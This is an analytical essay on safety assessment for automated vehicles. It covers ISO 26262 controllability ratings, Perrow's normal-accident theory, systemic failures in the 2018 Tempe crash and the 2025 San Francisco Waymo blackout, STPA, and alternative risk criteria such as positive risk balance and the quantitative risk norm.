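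The most independent test took place in November 2021, when eight members of Oxbotica's engineering team spent about four hours trying the method. They considered Selenium, the company's Level 4 system, running in vehicles at a BP oil refinery in Lingen, Germany, with a human operator nearby or in a remote control room. The engineers liked that the model kept the operator "inside the control loop" rather than above it as a supervisor. They also pointed out that even a Level 4 system has to manage transfers of control to and from its operator.

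They agreed less when they filled in the table of responsibilities, and their individual answers were very different although they all worked on the same system. Some had different ideas of what Selenium needed to do at the refinery, such as whether it had to reverse. Monkhouse could not tell whether the method was unreliable or the exercise had been poorly explained, but thought that discussing the differences was useful. That is plausible, because a team that does not agree on who is responsible for safety needs to discover this before the vehicle is on the road. But such differences also mean that two teams could start with different tables and find different hazards.

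The engineers could not apply the whole method to Selenium in four hours, though they said they intended to use it. Monkhouse acknowledged that the case studies had been designed to show where the method worked, not where it failed. Nobody had yet compared it with the ordinary version by having separate teams use the two on a real product. It was unclear whether the added questions about timing helped. The list of driving tasks covered a single vehicle and left out the actions of pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, so the method could not fill the gap in how engineers rate other people's ability to react.

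### Rating every hazard as uncontrollable

Some of these difficulties may have a much simpler solution. Schildbach argues that controllability will generally rise to C3 for vehicles at Level 3 or above, so most safety goals will receive high grades. He counts this among the difficulties of using ISO 26262, but attributes it mainly to the general complexity of automated vehicles, which engineers have ways of managing. On this view, they can keep the standard, rate controllability as C3 and accept the extra work.

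This has advantages. Nobody has to guess how a passenger or a distracted driver will react, and experts have one fewer rating to disagree about. Severity and exposure still separate hazards to some extent, giving grades from quality management to D. The approach is also cautious, because counting other road users' reactions could only lower the grade.

The extra cost may be manageable too. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict requirement between two parts of a system if either part can meet it alone and they are sufficiently independent. Two separate braking systems, for example, could each meet a lower grade than a single one would need. Splitting a requirement is harder for software because, as Schildbach notes, separate teams often make the same errors. If software with different grades runs on one computer without adequate separation, all of it has to meet the highest grade.

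Engineers also get less credit for improving a design under a blanket rating. A car that slows gradually after a fault, giving drivers behind time to react, is safer than one that stops abruptly, but the two may get the same grade if both are C3. A grade of D also does not specify what the car should do after detecting a fault. Schildbach points out that an automated vehicle has to keep operating when a part fails, whereas the standard was designed mainly for systems that can switch off. He expected the second edition to address this. He also thought it difficult to verify safety goals for software based on machine learning, and a stricter grade does not make that easier.

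C3 is a sensible default for a driverless taxi. Schildbach's reason is that the person in the car may be blind, disabled or untrained. That applies better to a Level 4 taxi than to a Level 3 car, whose user must be able to take over. An engineer could still choose C3 for the Level 3 car, but would then have to make it safe even if the user never responded, which is roughly what the workshop's participants wanted.

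## What is interactive complexity, and why does it hide hazards?

Engineers can rate only the hazards they have listed, even if they settle one of the three ratings by treating every hazard as uncontrollable. Some hazards are hard to list because they come from the way parts affect each other, and can arise even when every part works as its designers intended. The American sociologist Charles Perrow called systems prone to such hazards interactively complex. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* started a long argument about whether anyone can make such systems safe.

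### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed there. Three of the failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

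Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. On an assembly line, interactions are linear. If one station breaks down, the stations after it run out of work, and everyone can see why. Interactions are complex when they follow unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in one can disrupt the other.

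Coupling describes how directly trouble in one part affects the rest. In a tightly coupled system, operators cannot pause the process, change the order of steps or easily find substitutes. A university is loosely coupled because a colleague can take an absent teacher's class.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

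Perrow argued that in a system with complex interactions and tight coupling, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called such an accident "normal", though it may be very rare, because the system's design makes it inevitable. Adding safeguards may not help. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that they make the system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

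Perrow thought society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign such systems if a single accident could kill hundreds of people. But he also thought most accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, came from avoidable mistakes.

### Are such accidents really inevitable?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They studied organisations such as American air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organisations. They attributed the good records to expertise, close attention to small problems and trust in front-line staff. On a carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

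Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticised both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident and airliners crashed very rarely. Mining, which he rated as less tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. One reason for the mismatch is that Perrow classified whole industries, although engineers can design two plants in the same industry very differently. He also acknowledged that he may have judged some systems' complexity by how often they had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

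They also objected that Perrow considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They can also limit the harm without knowing its cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that engineers can fit lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

They objected that the organisations the high-reliability researchers studied had an easier problem. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so one mistake rarely spreads. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone landings in bad weather. By the researchers' own account, people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work, and the technology changed slowly. A robotaxi company that regularly changes its software and moves into new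 cities has neither advantage.

These objections defeat the claim that accidents are inevitable in certain industries. Leveson and colleagues still agreed with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make a design riskier, and engineers can act on that.

### How well does the theory fit cars?

A car crash rarely kills more than a few people, so Perrow's case for abandoning some technologies does not carry over to automated driving. Road traffic is also fairly loosely coupled, because drivers leave gaps, take other routes and stop when they are unsure. An automated car that can pull over safely has the same kind of slack, though a convoy of vehicles driving a few metres apart has much less.

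The interactions are complex because a car shares the road with strangers who react to what it does, and it must react to them in turn. In *Safety, complexity and automated driving*, Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021) describe such behaviour as emergent, meaning that it comes from interactions among the parts and that people could not have predicted it from what they knew about the parts. A simple example is a traffic jam that forms on a motorway without a crash or roadworks.

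A fleet adds a kind of coupling that Perrow's chart of industries does not capture, because its cars can depend on each other even when they are far apart on the road. Unlike a thousand human drivers, who make different mistakes, a thousand robotaxis with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day and all call the same control room for help.

### When nothing has broken

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander without any part failing. As Leveson and colleagues explain, the spacecraft's legs sent brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs, the software and the engines all met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how unfolding the legs would affect the engine control.

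Two common methods of safety analysis can easily miss this. One is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers take each component in turn, list the ways it can fail and work out the consequences. For the lander, they might write "sensor gives no signal" or "engine does not start". They would have no reason to list a normal signal from a working leg.

Fault tree analysis goes in the opposite direction. Engineers start from an unwanted event, such as the engines stopping too soon, and work back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. They can include "software receives a landing signal in flight" as a cause, but only if they think of it, and engineers who are looking for faulty parts may not.

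Engineers can also give each cause a probability and multiply the probabilities when two things must both go wrong. Suppose each of two seals fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, both seals will fail about once in a million flights. If the failure of one always causes the other to fail, both will fail once in 1,000 flights. Leveson and colleagues note that confidence in a backup seal contributed to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986. The main seal failed and the backup failed with it. Two cameras on a car could also fail together if low sun blinds both.

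Burton and colleagues found that the rules for British motorways could create a hazard even when no part is broken. On a smart motorway, a red X above a lane means the lane is closed and drivers must leave it. At the time, the regulation for automated lane keeping did not mention these signs or require a car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with the regulation and drive past a red X towards a broken-down vehicle. Human drivers who saw it carry on might follow.

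The researchers suggested that roadside equipment could direct all the automated cars out of a closed lane together. They acknowledged that this would create new interactions and give attackers a way to affect many cars at once. Perrow warned about this kind of side effect. It would be simpler to require every car to recognise the sign and either leave the lane by itself or stop before the sign.

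### Ten conditions, nearly ten million combinations

Testing the finished car in every situation would take too long. Suppose engineers describe a road scene by ten conditions, such as rain, light, traffic and road surface, and give each condition five possible values. That makes 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute each, testing them all would take more than 18 years. An eleventh condition would make it more than 90 years.

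The total exaggerates the difficulty in some ways. A thousand simulators could run every combination in the ten-condition list in a week, and many combinations are nearly identical or never occur. If engineers only want to test every pair of values at least once, such as heavy rain with low sun, they need a few dozen well-chosen tests, because each test covers 45 pairs.

But a hazard may need three or four conditions at once, which tests of pairs could miss. The list also leaves out how other drivers respond and the order in which things happen, and the lander was lost because of the timing of events. Most importantly, someone chose the ten conditions and may have left out one that matters, such as a power cut across half a city.

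### The semantic gap

Engineers also need to know what the car should do in each test. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified.

An engineer who wants a car to make way for emergency vehicles might specify that it should pull over when it detects a siren behind it. But the intention is to let a fire engine through, and on a narrow street that might mean driving on to the next junction because stopping would block the road. The engineer can add a rule for narrow streets, then another for when the next junction is blocked, and still not have written down everything a sensible driver would understand.

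Burton and McDermid trace the gap to three causes. The first is that the surroundings are complicated and unpredictable. The second is that the system and its interactions with people and other machines are also complicated and unpredictable. The third is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. When a person drives, much of the specification can be left unwritten. For example, a driving instructor can tell a pupil to take care near schools because the pupil already knows what children are like.

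Learned components widen the gap. Engineers use them for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, where nobody can write a complete rule, so they have no complete rule to check the software against. They have to judge it by examples, like the perception specialists Habibullah and colleagues interviewed.

A high score on those examples can be hard to interpret, because scattered errors and consecutive ones can produce the same score. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the software gets 99.9% of them right. In an hour, it will get 36 of 36,000 pictures wrong. If the errors are scattered, the car can probably ignore them by comparing each picture with the ones before it. If all 36 are consecutive pictures of the same person in an unusual coat, the car will fail to recognise that person for almost four seconds.

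*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses Perrow's theory to argue that giving artificial intelligence a larger role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so makes normal accidents more likely. This is plausible, but it is a deduction from the theory, not a finding about accident rates. A learned component can also make a system safer if it recognises dangers that older software missed.

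The difficulty also depends on the task. Burton and McDermid contrast two software systems. One reads speed limit signs and warns the driver, and the other recognises pedestrians for an automated car in a city. Signs come in a few standard designs, and a driver can ignore a wrong warning. The researchers suggest that regulators consider how hard a task is to specify before deciding whether to allow a system on the road.

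### Three layers of failure, and the death in Tempe

Burton and colleagues call a failure systemic when it comes from interactions among a system's parts, or between the system and its surroundings, and not from a faulty part alone. They look for the causes of such failures in three layers. They developed this framework in a wider study, *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), which drew partly on accidents in aviation, healthcare, railways and other fields. The study also found that some industries had become steadily safer over many years, which is further evidence against treating accidents as inevitable.

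Burton and colleagues applied the framework to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dual carriageway. They took the facts from the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded its prediction of the pedestrian's path and started again. It determined that a collision was unavoidable 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed it not to brake in that situation, to keep the car from braking hard for things that were not there. They assumed that the safety driver would take over, but the driver was watching something on a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency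 braking so that it would not interfere with the system under test.

| Layer | What it covers | What went wrong in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and human factors | The design, its safety analysis, and what operators and road users do | The software could not settle on what it had detected, and the design relied on an inattentive driver |
| Management | How companies organise development, operation and maintenance | Uber assessed the risks poorly and did not supervise its safety drivers effectively |
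| Governance | Laws, standards and regulators | Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing effectively |

The investigators judged the driver's inattention to be the most probable cause. The layers help to explain why that inattention was so dangerous. If a person is ready to brake, it is reasonable to suppress false braking and to switch off a second braking system that might conflict with the first. But both decisions relied on the same person, whom Uber had given a dull monitoring job with little supervision. Burton and colleagues also mention market pressure and a state government that wanted to attract business as well as regulate it.

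The Tempe crash is weaker evidence for the limits of the older methods. A simple fault tree for "car hits pedestrian" would have shown that once the software got something wrong, only the driver could prevent a death. Uber's problem was more that it had not done this kind of analysis well. Perrow would probably have called the crash avoidable, as Burton and colleagues do. They also applied their framework after investigators had found the causes, so the case cannot show that the framework would have revealed the danger beforehand.

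The management layer is still worth analysing, because decisions there can affect safety in ways that managers do not expect. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans to return to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because hurried work had to be redone, and made the resulting design much less safe. This surprised the managers, though it probably would not have surprised safety engineers.

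### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping in the road. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

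Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour later gave city supervisors a similar account. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped at first, but their requests increasingly overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening.

A calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. These numbers are invented, as Waymo has not published its own. A test with a few cars, or a small power cut, would not reveal the problem. Waymo said its approach had worked in smaller outages.

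In January 2026 a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). City officials later had company figures showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). One car could stop several times, so fewer cars may have been involved.

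KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests for help, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. A stopped car could therefore delay a fire engine while the people who might have moved it were busy with other stopped cars.

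Lost mobile service may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog. Both problems could have occurred, but they need different remedies, because hiring more remote staff does not help a car that cannot contact them.

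This is a good example of a systemic failure. Requesting help is safer than guessing, and each car did roughly what its designers intended. The danger came from hundreds of these requests arriving at once, which was foreseeable. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

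Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce requests, but it also removes a check the company had added as a precaution. The change does less for other emergencies. ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reported that the mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

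### Analysing control instead of faults

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control instead of analysing faults. A driver, a computer or a manager controls something using a model of its current state. If the model is wrong, a sensible command can be dangerous. The Mars lander's software, for example, shut down the engines because its model wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) turns this idea into a procedure. Monkhouse's method for shared driving, described earlier, adapts it. *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023) sets out the four steps of the original STPA. The San Francisco power cut can illustrate them.

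1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss might be a death because an ambulance arrived late. The hazard is a robotaxi standing where it blocks the road. The analysts turn this into a constraint, that a robotaxi must not block an emergency route.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. Remote workers send confirmations to cars, cars send requests and pictures to workers, and managers decide how many workers are on duty.
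3. **Find the unsafe commands.** The analysts put each command through the same questions as in Monkhouse's method, including whether it could come at the wrong time. A confirmation that arrives ten minutes late leaves a car standing in a junction.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** The worker may have too many requests, the mobile network may be down, or managers may have planned for smaller power cuts. The analysts then write requirements, for example that a car without an answer after a certain time must move out of the junction by itself.

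Nothing has to break at any step, and managers appear in the same diagram as the cars. However, the example benefits from hindsight. Analysts who had left the remote workers out of the diagram in step 2 would not have found the problem in steps 3 and 4. Burton and McDermid say that all such methods can reveal only what the chosen model includes. They recommend STPA over fault trees, but as far as they know, people applying it to automated driving have concentrated on the technology and its operators and have not analysed how failures pass between the three layers.

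### What practitioners find hard

Nouri and colleagues interviewed 14 safety experts in the Swedish car industry in early 2023 about using STPA when a car maker and its suppliers share the work. STPA requires a diagram of the whole system, which few people in the industry can draw. Twelve experts said that car makers and suppliers do not share full technical information. Twelve also said that the supplier of a subsystem does not receive a definition of the complete vehicle function, and eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. A supplier cannot complete the first step of STPA without this information.

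A supplier could guess the missing parts, but a wrong guess may make the analysis wrong too. Guessing also adds work. In the researchers' example, a company that makes a camera system would have to model eight elements to analyse the two it builds. They estimated that this would take four times the effort, which is only a rough guide because some elements are much harder to analyse than others.

Vocabulary also causes trouble, because ISO 26262 uses "item" for what STPA calls a "system". Published guides place the search for unsafe commands at different points in the standard's process. The researchers also found no established way to link a car maker's analysis to its suppliers' analyses, so a company that changes one component may struggle to identify which safety requirements the change affects.

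The researchers proposed a version of STPA in which the car maker analyses the whole vehicle and passes safety requirements to its suppliers, each of which analyses only its own part against them. Of the 14 interviewees, 11 recommended this version for suppliers over ordinary STPA, without knowing which was the researchers' own idea. But they were judging a made-up example and had not applied either version to it themselves. The researchers, two of whom worked at Volvo Cars, had also drawn up the list of difficulties before asking the experts to confirm it.

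The proposal makes STPA more practical by restoring some of the boundaries STPA was meant to look across. Participants in the 2017 workshop had complained that companies analyse their own products and make assumptions about everyone else's. Under the new version, the car maker has to find every dangerous interaction between suppliers' parts, because each supplier can see only its own. If the car maker leaves the control room out of its diagram, a camera supplier following the method correctly will never find out that cars can queue for help.

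## Which concepts of risk have been proposed instead?

No design removes every hazard, so engineers have to decide how much residual risk they can leave in the car. They usually judge it using ratings that work poorly without a driver. Under ISO 26262, they also judge hazards one at a time. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard does not explicitly require an estimate of the whole vehicle's risk.

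Suppose a car has 300 hazards, and engineers accept each one because it should kill someone only once in a billion hours of driving. Together, the hazards would kill someone about once in 3.3 million hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 100 million miles, roughly the distance Americans drive per fatal crash. The car would therefore be no safer than a human driver, even though engineers had accepted every hazard.

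### Positive risk balance

The car industry's favourite alternative is positive risk balance, the criterion that automated driving should cause less harm overall than human driving in comparable conditions. An ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry proposed it in 2017, saying that a licence requires "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The commission also wanted to minimise the risk to vulnerable road users, but companies usually mention only the positive risk balance. A joint safety publication by car makers and suppliers, released by BMW Group, presents its test methods as a way to "demonstrate the positive risk balance".

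To apply the criterion, engineers estimate how much harm human drivers would cause on the same roads and how much the automated cars will cause, then compare the two. They don't need a controllability rating, because the totals already reflect how well everyone reacted. The totals also include harm from hazards nobody listed, once that harm has happened.

Making the conditions comparable is difficult. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car on empty city streets in good weather. Its maker compares it with the average human driver, who has a 12-year-old car, also drives on snowy country roads at dusk, and is sometimes drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. If a company kept its cars to the safest roads and compared them with the state average, they could look much safer than human drivers without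 driving any better.

Even a comparison that accounts for roads and weather can mislead if the cars have different safety equipment. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths in ordinary cars and would cause 70 in new cars with automatic emergency braking. If an automated driving system in those new cars causes 90, its maker can truthfully report 10% fewer deaths, although the system drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of emergency braking offsets the system's mistakes. They cite an analysis by the researcher Noah Goodall in which a feature that drivers had to supervise was associated with 11% more crashes when on than off.

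### When the total falls but one group suffers

Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose a country has 100 road deaths a year, including 30 pedestrians. Automated cars take over all the driving, the amount of traffic stays the same, and deaths fall to 80, including 40 pedestrians. The balance is positive because 20 fewer people die, but pedestrian deaths have risen by a third while deaths among everyone else have fallen from 70 to 40.

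The people inside the cars gain most and also get the convenience, while pedestrians take on extra risk for someone else's benefit. Goodall, whom Koopman and Widen quote, thought a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable". A 2020 European Commission report on ethics went further and recommended that no category of road user face more risk, even if total harm falls. It also suggested that automated vehicles drive in a way that reduces existing inequalities, which could mean giving cyclists more room than human drivers do.

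This rule can increase total deaths. If the country rejects the automated cars, 10 fewer pedestrians die each year, but so do 30 more people in other groups. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the population. Almost any change to traffic will make some small group worse off, such as cyclists over 70 in one town, so a workable rule has to specify which groups it protects. Koopman and Widen's candidates include children, older people, road workers and people with darker skin.

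The University of York's *Building trust in automated driving systems* (2020) compares positive risk balance to average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. The paper doubts that positive risk balance will win legal and social acceptance by itself. It discusses an alternative from British safety practice, the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

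In the example, engineers would ask what could prevent some of the 40 pedestrian deaths. If driving more slowly near crossings would save a dozen people and add two minutes to a journey, the maker would have to do it, even if pedestrian deaths had not risen. But somebody still has to decide how many minutes or pounds a saved life is worth, and car companies and pedestrians may disagree.

### A budget for harm

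A Swedish-led group, several of whom worked for companies developing automated vehicles, tried to replace the standard's hazard analysis. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) starts with the harm that society will tolerate and works backwards to requirements for the car.

They had several reasons for abandoning the usual list of hazards and driving situations. The list is almost endless, and it treats driving situations as given, whereas an automated car influences which ones it meets. If a fault limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, an ordinary driver may discover this too late, so engineers treat the fault as a hazard. An automated car that detects the fault can slow down and leave a larger gap. How often it needs to brake hard then depends on its own decisions, so statistics about human drivers are a poor guide to its exposure to such situations.

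The method has four steps:

1. **Set the norm.** Engineers divide consequences into classes, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and set a maximum frequency for each. They can include lesser troubles, such as frightening a pedestrian or denting a bumper.
2. **Define the incident types.** They sort every possible incident into types that do not overlap. One type might be a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 kilometres an hour, and another a collision at 10 to 70.
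3. **Share out the budget.** They give each type a maximum frequency and use injury data to estimate its consequences. For every class of consequence, the contributions from all the types must add up to less than the class's limit.
4. **Write the safety goals.** Each type becomes one goal, for example to keep low-speed collisions with pedestrians and cyclists below their permitted frequency.

The table shows the third step for two incident types, with invented numbers in events per 100 million hours of driving. It uses an illustrative split from Warg and colleagues, in which 70% of low-speed collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones.

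| | Permitted collisions | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision below 10 km/h | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Collision at 10 to 70 km/h | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | – | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Limit | – | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The total number of moderate injuries is over the limit. If the engineers lower the permitted number of slow collisions from 10 to 6, those collisions cause 1.8 moderate injuries instead of 3. The total falls to 4.8, which is within the limit, but the safety goal is now harder to meet.

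The budget covers harm from every cause, whether a broken sensor, a software error or a camera that cannot see in fog, so engineers do not need separate analyses for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Because it is a frequency, it also shows how failures add up, which ASIL grades do not. A safety goal graded A may depend on thousands of pieces of software, each also graded A. If a thousand of them each cause one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the car has one every 10,000 hours.

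Warg and colleagues leave the actual limits to society and the state of the art. They acknowledge that the method may seem controversial because it amounts to declaring that "we're allowed to kill and injure these many persons". They reply that existing standards also permit some deaths, only less openly. That is a good reply, since a regulator can dispute a published number more easily than a hidden one.

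Warg and colleagues also recognised that, if children were harder to detect than adults, a company could meet the limit on deaths while assigning all its permitted deaths to collisions with children. They thought this would hardly be acceptable, but the limit alone would not prevent it. In the example of the 80 deaths, the fleet would meet a total limit of 90. It would meet every safety goal if the company had set the limit on pedestrian deaths at 45, but not if it had set it at 30.

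The claim that the list of incident types is complete also needs qualifying. Anyone can make a list complete by adding "all other incidents", but engineers will still not know what those incidents are or how often they will happen. Warg and colleagues also argue that the intended function needs no separate safety analysis, because its specification can simply be to "drive safely from A to B". This does not narrow the semantic gap, because someone still has to work out what driving safely means in a particular situation, such as on a narrow street with a fire engine behind.

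Engineers also need evidence that the car will stay within the limits. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving 16 hours a day would take more than four years to log 100 million hours, and its software would change many times in that time.

### Risk when knowledge is incomplete

A company may estimate that risk is low because the car is safe or because nobody knows enough about how it could go wrong. Burton and McDermid therefore consider both the size of the estimate and how uncertain it is. They divide the uncertainty into three kinds, and the example of a car overtaking a horse and rider can illustrate them.

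Specification uncertainty is uncertainty about what the car should do. Perhaps no one has decided how much room it should leave, or whether it should wait behind a nervous horse for ten minutes. The company, the regulator and the rider may also disagree about how much risk is tolerable.

Technical uncertainty concerns what the car will do. Its software might recognise a horse in daylight but lose track of it at dusk, or react differently to two scenes that look the same to a person. A small error in the estimated distance can also spread through the system and suddenly change how the car behaves.

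Assurance uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the safety case should be believed. For example, twenty successful overtakes of a horse on a test track are weak evidence if the same calm horse was used each time. The safety case may also become outdated as the software changes or the public becomes less tolerant of risk.

Burton and McDermid also distinguish uncertainty by how well people can describe it. Sometimes engineers can estimate a probability, such as how often the camera misses a horse, if they have enough pictures of horses. In other cases, they can only describe a plausible situation, such as a horse that bolts. In the worst case, they have never thought about horses at all. Burton and McDermid call this ontological uncertainty and argue that only something outside the system can reveal it, because neither the car nor the people assuring it can detect that anything is missing.

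This is why Burton and McDermid think ISO 21448 does not go far enough. Engineers following the standard look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, and then argue that few unknown ones remain. The standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "few". Burton and McDermid think some will inevitably remain in a complex system, so they want the car to be resilient, meaning able to absorb events nobody foresaw, as well as robust against those engineers did foresee. A car that slows down when it cannot identify an object is resilient in this way, provided slowing down is safe there.

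Their conditions for deployment concern how complex the driving task is, whether anyone has defined a tolerable residual risk, and whether suitable regulations and standards exist. Judged on complexity alone, a shuttle on a fenced site would be much easier to approve than a taxi in central London. They expect companies and regulators to keep checking the safety case even after the conditions are met and the cars are in use.

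This approach suits the engineers' complaint, which is mostly about knowledge. But it does not provide a rule for combining the three kinds of uncertainty or set a limit on any of them. In the example, applying it means asking where the figure of 80 deaths came from. If it is a forecast with a plausible range of 60 to 110, nobody has shown that the balance is positive. Two regulators could agree about that range and still disagree about whether to allow the cars.

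Burton and McDermid also limit their proposal to systems that use machine learning for specific tasks, such as recognising pedestrians. They exclude end-to-end systems, in which learned software does the whole job, because these raise questions that need much more research. Their conditions therefore offer little help with end-to-end software such as Tesla's.

Monkhouse has also returned to residual risk in "Automated Driving (AD) Residual Risk", written with Michael Orgill, a colleague at HORIBA MIRA. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, published the paper in December 2025. The programme for the club's *Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026* (2026) lists their talk on 11 February, in a session on new approaches. The club offers the full proceedings to its members, so most readers cannot read the paper's argument.

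HORIBA MIRA's earlier *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) considers collisions, but also injuries from hard braking or a moving door, fires, medical emergencies and assaults on board. Bus drivers deal with some of these in addition to driving. The report's risk framework requires performance that people can argue is acceptably safe "in the context of use". A vehicle might therefore meet the requirement on a quiet campus in the daytime but not on a city's last service on a Saturday night.

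### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, propose changing the definition of safety. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a vehicle is safe if it meets a set of constraints and a safety case shows that it does. An excellent result on one constraint does not compensate for breaking another. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, already defines safety through a safety case, but it lets the people who write the case decide what counts as acceptable.

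Their paper on net risk lists what they think the constraints should cover. An acceptable vehicle would need to:

- have a positive risk balance in comparable conditions
- avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups
- avoid driving that would be negligent in a human
- follow the industry's safety standards
- satisfy regulators about particular behaviours as well as overall risk
- deal with ethical and equity concerns.

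Koopman and Widen support the longer list with incidents that the older definitions don't cover well. In San Francisco, the fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitely harmed anyone, and some cars had stopped to avoid a crash. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that needs emergency services unusually often. In another incident, cars were stranded when a concert away from their street overloaded the mobile network. ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people, so an engineer using that definition could overlook all these incidents.

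They also propose widening the definition of risk to reflect how much a loss matters to the people affected, and the definition of loss to include harm to animals and wider harm to society. For example, a robotaxi that was exactly as safe as a human driver could still increase deaths by attracting bus passengers, because travelling by public transport is much safer than travelling in a car with a human driver.

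The constraint on negligence covers dangerous driving that could otherwise be excused by a fleet's good average safety record. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but whose remaining victims all die because a car rolled through a stop sign. They took the idea from an American recall of driving software that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. A person who killed someone this way could not use other people's worse driving as a defense. The American road safety regulator treats defects similarly. It looks for dangerous patterns and, as Koopman and Widen note, has not historically asked whether a vehicle reduces risk overall.

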